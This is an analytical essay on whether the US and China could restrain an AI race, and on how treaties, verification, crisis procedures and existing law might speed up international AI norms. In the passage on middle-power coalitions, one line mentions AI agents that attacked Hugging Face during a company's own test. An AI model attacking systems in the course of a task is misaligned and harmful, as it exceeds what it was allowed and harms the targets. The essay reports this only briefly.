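American leaders mostly talk as if winning were what mattered. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's promise to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, a government would talk this way if it thought the winner's advantage was close to 1 and the harm from losing control was modest.

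Washington has also shown some interest in safety, in its talks with Beijing and in the White House accord. But a government can want an emergency channel with a rival and still race against it, and the accord includes no call for companies to slow down.

It is harder to say what Beijing wants. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Alibaba's announcement shows that a large Chinese company is trying to build it, but not that there is a national programme. China's support for international rules could reflect concern about the danger, but a country that is behind also benefits from rules that slow the leader. Its objections to American chip controls suggest that it wants to catch up, whether or not it wants superintelligence.

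The chip controls are hard to interpret because they would make sense both for a government that wanted to win and for one that wanted to be able to pause. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate at which ideas spread to the follower lengthens it to 14.9 months. The leader could use those extra weeks to pause for longer or to get further ahead.

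The controls may also make China less willing to hold back. In the main case of Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard with a 12% chance of winning pauses alongside the leader only if *C* is at least 3.56, compared with 1.59 for an equal rival. Gan finds a similar effect when the follower can expect a smaller share of control in an open race, because it then has less to gain from the agreement. So by strengthening its own position, the United States may find it easier to pause but harder to persuade China to join.

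### Governments are not single players

Both models treat each country as one rational player with fixed preferences, which neither the United States nor China is. An American president faces an election every four years, and a moratorium's benefits might come long after its drawbacks. Companies lobby for policies that suit them. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would also help Meta. Officials may also know less about AI than the models assume. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence.

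Roussel and colleagues accept the point and describe domestic politics as a set of "nested games" inside the international one. They concede that a ruling party trying to stay in power may make short-term decisions that go against the country's long-term interest. They argue, though, that every model leaves something out, and that adding all these players would make the results harder to understand and less widely applicable.

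This is a fair defence of their claim that self-interest doesn't always require a race, but it wouldn't support a prediction about what states will do. Domestic politics could also push towards restraint. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Britain gave up the slave trade partly because a determined minority held the balance of power in Parliament.

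The assumption that both countries consider a catastrophe equally bad may matter even more. Suppose one of two evenly matched governments sets *C* at 3 and the other sets it at 1. The less worried government races whatever its rival does. The more worried one would join a mutual pause but not pause alone, so it races too. Persuading one government of the danger is therefore not enough unless it becomes worried enough to pause alone.

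### What they would have to believe

Restraint would be in both countries' interests only if both governments believed that losing control of AI would be considerably worse than losing to each other, and that slowing down would make losing control much less likely. Leaders have no reason to give anything up for a pause if they think that superintelligence is impossible, that engineers will control it easily, or that catastrophe is coming whatever governments do.

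A pause would also be easier to justify if both states were less afraid of coming second. If they accepted Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, they would expect less advantage from winning, and a smaller fear of catastrophe would be enough to justify a pause. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A government could therefore race, or even attack, because it wrongly expects its rival to gain an advantage.

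Even with those beliefs, two evenly matched rivals would still be in a trust game. Each would have to expect the other to hold back, or at least expect to discover cheating in time to respond. Each would also have to be willing to resume development if the other cheated, and its rival would have to believe this. American and Chinese leaders have recently said more about the dangers of AI, but neither government has publicly acted as though it trusts the other to stop.

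## Can norm formation be made faster for AI?

In November 2026, governments gave their experts two more years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. That is quick by diplomatic standards, but the technology could change a lot before they finish. Lawyers and researchers have proposed several ways to save time, and governments have tried most of them on other technologies, with mixed results.

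### How fast is fast enough?

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. They time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, put the doubling time at roughly four months.

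At four months per doubling, the length of tasks AI models can handle would double six times during a two-year mandate, a 64-fold increase. If the best models can now handle 16-hour tasks, their successors in two years would handle 1,024-hour tasks, or about six months of full-time work.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 8.2 | About 295 times |
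| 4 months | 6 | 64 times |
| 196 days | 3.7 | About 13 times |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, so the result depends heavily on which years one extrapolates from. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a level the best models had reached by the spring of 2026. And the trend can't continue forever, because a four-month doubling time would multiply task length by more than a billion billion over Nye's two decades.

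Task length is also a poor measure of danger, which depends on what the task is, who can use the model, and how well its targets can defend themselves. A model that can do six months of bookkeeping may be far less dangerous than one that can break into a hospital's network in an hour. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, instead measure progress by what goes into a model, which isn't a measure of danger either. They estimate that more computing power, better algorithms and improvements after training together have the same effect as multiplying training computation by more than 30 each year. Over two years, that would be a factor of more than 900.

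How quickly governments need to agree depends on the rule. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches doesn't go out of date as models get better, but a limit on the computing power used to train a model does, because algorithms improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years developers could stay within the limit and train a model that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start. Negotiators who want a numerical limit have to finish quickly or let someone change the number later.

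### Using the law that already exists

Governments can avoid a negotiation if existing law covers what AI does. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from technology company leaders make international legal work urgent. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, did similar work on cyber operations during the pandemic, when he and other lawyers formed the Oxford Process. The group published statements on how international law protects health care, elections and infrastructure from computer attacks. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that more than 100 leaders in the field signed each statement, and that the group plans to address AI.

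Lawyers can write such statements without waiting for government instructions, but for the same reason the statements don't bind governments. *International governance is responsive to certain authorities*, an essay on why international law moves slowly, classes scholarship as a "secondary" authority, which governments may consult but don't have to.

Existing law can also be too general. In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Its operators had apparently programmed it to fly to the area, and its software then chose the target, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026). The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, but they contain no shared standard for deciding whether sending such a drone into a city counts as a deliberate attack.

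Some lawyers hope that customary law can fill these gaps quickly. In 1965 the space lawyer Bin Cheng suggested that UN resolutions on outer space might have created "instant" custom. He argued that custom depended on states accepting a rule as binding, which they could do in a single vote. The International Law Commission later rejected instant custom, but the International Court of Justice had said in 1969 that custom could form in a short time if practice was widespread and almost uniform, including among the states most affected.

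Satellites are the best precedent for forming a norm quickly. Sputnik passed over many countries without permission in October 1957, and none of them formally objected. Within a few years, governments accepted that a satellite could orbit over any country. But this norm permitted something both superpowers wanted to do, rather than restraining them.

El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA* discusses whether custom on AI is now forming, and notes that the many declarations, principles and standards increasingly overlap. But declarations alone don't make custom, and the United States and China, the states most affected by limits on advanced AI, have no uniform practice of restraint. If armies keep using AI to choose targets and few governments object, custom could even come to permit it.

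Respect for international law has also weakened. In *Trump has made the case for International Law*, Goldston quotes President Trump as saying "I don't need international law," but adds that states still obey many rules on trade, fishing and the environment because predictability suits them. Existing law is therefore likely to restrain AI mostly where states already want it to.

### Starting with a few states

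A few governments can usually agree faster than 190, and others can join later. Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and it now has more than 50 members. But latecomers need a reason to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with civilian nuclear power. *IAEA Solution* (2022) examines whether competitors in future technology races could make a similar bargain, sharing some technology in return for some restraint.

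That bargain is riskier with AI. Getting from a civilian reactor to a bomb takes much more work, and inspectors can monitor the fuel along the way. A hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose AI model, so a country that shared its best model might help a rival catch up.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest starting without the two leading states. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members to let AI companies into their markets only after mandatory testing and independent audits. They hope to have a shared programme ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Staying outside would become more expensive as the group grew, as with the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

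A company that wants customers in these countries would have a good reason to comply. But the rule wouldn't cover models that companies use only internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a company's own test. The importing countries also worry about falling behind. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its own requirements for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, a delay that El Espectador attributes partly to competitive pressure.

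Two rivals can also restrain themselves in parallel without negotiating limits. Brookings describes the 2024 US–China statement on nuclear weapons this way, because the two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but not whether to follow it. The best precedent is from the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from ships, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. A treaty would have taken longer, but there were no inspections, and the United States later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises. Both leaders wanted the cuts anyway, partly because the Soviet Union was falling apart and its weapons might have gone astray.

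### Treaties that can change

A framework treaty sets up a forum and general duties and leaves the difficult limits to later protocols, so governments can join before they agree on what to restrict. [Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that Singapore proposed a framework convention on AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026.

The time from a framework to its first substantial new protocol has varied widely.

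| Framework treaty | Later protocol | Years between them |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer, 1985 | CFC limits, 1987 | 2½ |
| Climate change, 1992 | Kyoto emission limits, 1997 | 5½ |
| Air pollution across borders, 1979 | Sulphur limits, 1985 | 5½ |
| Tobacco, 2003 | Controls on illicit trade, 2012 | 9½ |
| Inhumane weapons, 1980 | Blinding lasers, 1995 | 15 |

These five are well-known examples rather than a representative sample, and the table leaves out frameworks that never led to a protocol. Even so, they suggest that an early framework doesn't guarantee early limits. The Kyoto Protocol took another seven years to enter into force, and the United States never ratified it. A framework can also give opponents an easy way to delay limits, as the convention on inhumane weapons has done for autonomous weapons.

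Aviation has a faster procedure. The Chicago Convention of 1944 created a UN agency whose council can adopt technical standards by a two-thirds vote. A state that can't follow a standard must tell the others how its rules differ. [Re]Group Playbook argues that this adaptability carried aviation from propeller planes to jets that land themselves, and that AI resembles aviation more than nuclear weapons because it is already part of daily life. The comparison works well for shared AI testing methods or incident reports, since every country benefits when planes can land safely elsewhere, but less well for a limit that one country could profit by breaking.

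Governments may also sign sooner if they know they can get out. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty that limits the computing power used to train a model. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly provide for a dissatisfied member to leave. Finke recommends setting up a new organisation at the start which, after a fixed period, would specify when development could safely go further. Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

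Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. The other members would then have time to respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. Of 86 agreements in an earlier study, 28% had notice periods of four months or less. But notice protects only against open withdrawal, and a country could prepare in secret before giving it. In Gan's model, the time available to respond also shrinks during a pause as chips accumulate, so a notice period that is long enough in the first year may be too short in the third.

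A fixed end date creates other problems. Finke warns that companies expecting the limit to expire would prepare to expand as soon as it does, and would know exactly when to lobby against renewal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Expiry clauses probably make some governments more willing to sign, but neither case shows how much time this saves.

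### Rules that outsiders can check

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the US and China. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, claims that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, rivals could agree without trusting each other much, which might remove the longest part of the negotiation.

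The tools for this are not ready. An earlier article in Just Security, the legal journal that published both essays, says that there is no credible way to verify claims about models' abilities, training runs or safety measures, and that leading companies have no standard procedure for reporting serious incidents. Even if Martin and Kelly are right about what is possible, they may be wrong about what governments could have in place by the time they want to sign.

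Audits would also have to keep pace with the technology. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it can grow eightfold between yearly audits. Requiring audits before each large training run or release would make more sense than requiring them on fixed dates.

Governments that buy AI-enabled weapons can begin checking them without a treaty. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) describes how African governments could test suppliers' claims at the time of purchase and impose consequences if the claims are false. This testing would give inspectors some practice, but it wouldn't reveal what a rival power was building for itself.

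Some of the most successful arms-control tools took years to develop. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a case from the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 looked like the permitted SS-25 from outside, but the two carried different warheads. Engineers built a detector that distinguished the missiles by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

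Nuclear testing is a longer example. In 1976 an international group of scientists in Geneva began designing a network to detect underground explosions, and it ran several worldwide trials before talks on a complete test ban opened in 1994. When governments finally wanted to negotiate, they already knew a good deal about what monitors could detect, and they had a text in under three years. But the preparation took longer than the talks, and the treaty is still not in force.

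AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector yet. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* notes that inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, whereas a computation leaves no physical trace on a chip. An inspector in a data centre couldn't easily tell whether last month's work was for a medical model or a weapon. Fujimoto and Benz add that researchers can't yet look inside a model and produce evidence of its dangers that all experts would accept.

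Finke mentions a more radical design, in which each country would hold keys to the others' AI infrastructure and could stop their work by withholding them. This would almost eliminate the delay between a breach and a response. It would also let a rival shut down part of a country's economy, so governments would need extraordinary confidence in the design before accepting it.

### Plans made before a crisis

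A shock can make governments willing to act within days, but they still need something to agree on. After Chernobyl, governments worked from non-binding guidelines that the IAEA had already published. Chatham House recommends investing in AI safety institutes, networks of technical experts, and pre-negotiated agreements that governments could activate in an emergency. It argues that crises speed up the use of existing procedures but rarely create new ones.

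[Re]Group Playbook gives an example of a good procedure at work in late 2026, when bad data disrupted radar and radio links and American regulators grounded flights nationwide. More than 3,500 planes were already in the air. They all landed safely over four hours because controllers had standing instructions for clearing the sky and didn't need to diagnose the fault first.

An equivalent for AI could settle in advance who calls whom, which companies must hand over their logs, and who can cut off a runaway agent's access to computers. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, Lee (2026) suggests that emergency measures like these may be the minimum that divided governments can agree on, since a full agreement could take years. These measures also require little restraint in normal times.

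Plans made in advance may prepare for the wrong emergency. Chatham House thinks a narrow technical failure, such as one in banking or hospitals, would be easier to coordinate than broad disruption. WHO already had binding health regulations when COVID-19 arrived, but governments largely acted on their own. A plan for AI could fail similarly if Washington and Beijing disagreed over who had caused the damage.

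### Can AI make the negotiators faster?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research much more than politics. To illustrate, they imagine the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real decisions, later wrote that a choice made within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

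The forecast of a century's technological progress in ten years may well be wrong, but the argument about politics requires only that technology move modestly faster than political institutions. People still have to read proposals, consult allies and win votes, and many institutions meet on fixed schedules.

Suppose a two-year negotiation consists of six months of drafting and technical analysis and eighteen months of bargaining and waiting for political approval. If AI made the drafting and analysis ten times faster, the whole negotiation would still take 18.6 months. Even if drafting and analysis took no time, eighteen months would remain, enough for task length to double four and a half times, a 23-fold increase.

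Other researchers hope that AI will help with more than drafting. *Large Language Models and International Law* tests two uses: finding evidence of a customary rule and writing a draft treaty. It suggests that language models could search records of what states do and say more rigorously than lawyers usually do. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to build AI tools for deal-making before the need is urgent. A small country with few diplomats could gain a lot from a system that quickly compared every proposal.

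AI might also mislead negotiators. A language model can produce a convincing account of a customary rule that doesn't exist, and a government could try to influence the model's answers by publishing large numbers of favourable documents online. Drafting also doesn't seem to be what delays most agreements. In Geneva in November, delegates produced new wording on autonomous weapons within hours, but Russia still wouldn't accept a mandate to negotiate. AI would help more if it made cheating easier to detect, because that could change what governments were willing to accept.

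### The case against hurrying

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and armies depend on it and its course is difficult to change.

A British law of 1865 shows the danger of acting early. It limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead of them. Parliament wrote the law for heavy steam engines, but the speed limits also applied to the first motor cars and lasted until 1896. An international rule could be harder to correct than a national law, because every member country might have to agree to the change.

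Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, describe a similar choice between regulating too much, which could lose the benefits of AI, and regulating too little, which could be disastrous for safety and security. The dilemma is less severe for rules that produce information. Requiring companies to report incidents lets governments learn about a large danger sooner, and wastes some paperwork if the danger turns out to be small. A permanent limit on computing power would be a much larger gamble.

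Some matters may also be best settled while nobody knows who will benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that agreements to share power after very advanced AI arrives may be possible only beforehand, because the winner would have little reason to share. The superpowers, for example, agreed not to claim the Moon before either had landed people there.

Moving quickly can also leave governments out. Goldberg says in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that rich and poor countries see the risks of AI very differently. If the countries that build advanced models write the rules quickly, they may address runaway agents but ignore access to the technology, which matters more to many other countries. The excluded states could then refuse to apply the rules or offer companies a place to avoid them. A small group can reduce the problem by publishing its drafts and giving later members a vote on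 changes, but both steps take time.

Finally, a treaty signed quickly may change nothing. The Kellogg–Briand Pact, in which states renounced war as an instrument of national policy, took about sixteen months from France's first proposal in April 1927 to signature. It had no inspectors or penalties. Japan, one of the original signatories, invaded Manchuria in 1931.

### Which methods have the best record?

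The ranking below is a judgement about the historical evidence for each method, not about which method would help most with AI. It gives the most weight to cases where similar governments succeeded with a method and failed without it.

| Rank | Method | Best evidence for it | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verification technology built beforehand | Satellites helped make missile limits possible in 1972, after a similar proposal failed in 1964 | The complete test ban has a working monitoring network but is not in force |
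| 2 | Starting with a few states | Three governments finished the 1963 test ban in ten days | France and China stayed out and went on testing in the atmosphere |
| 3 | Framework treaty with later protocols | The ozone agreements | Slow or weak results on climate and weapons |
| 4 | Crisis procedures drafted beforehand | The Chernobyl conventions | COVID-19, despite existing health regulations |
| 5 | Audit and reporting rules | Nuclear inspections at declared sites | Secret programmes elsewhere, and few proven methods for AI |
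| 6 | Expiry and exit clauses | The Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 25-year term | Little evidence that they save time |
| 7 | Existing law and quick custom | Free passage for satellites | No clear case of quick custom restraining an unwilling great power |

The order of the middle three is the least certain, because each has one strong success and at least one prominent failure. Verification technology ranks first because the same two superpowers failed to agree without it and succeeded with it, although other conditions had also changed. It is also one of the slowest methods to prepare, so governments that want to limit advanced AI in the 2030s would have to pay for the detectors and trial inspections now, before they know whether they will agree to use them.
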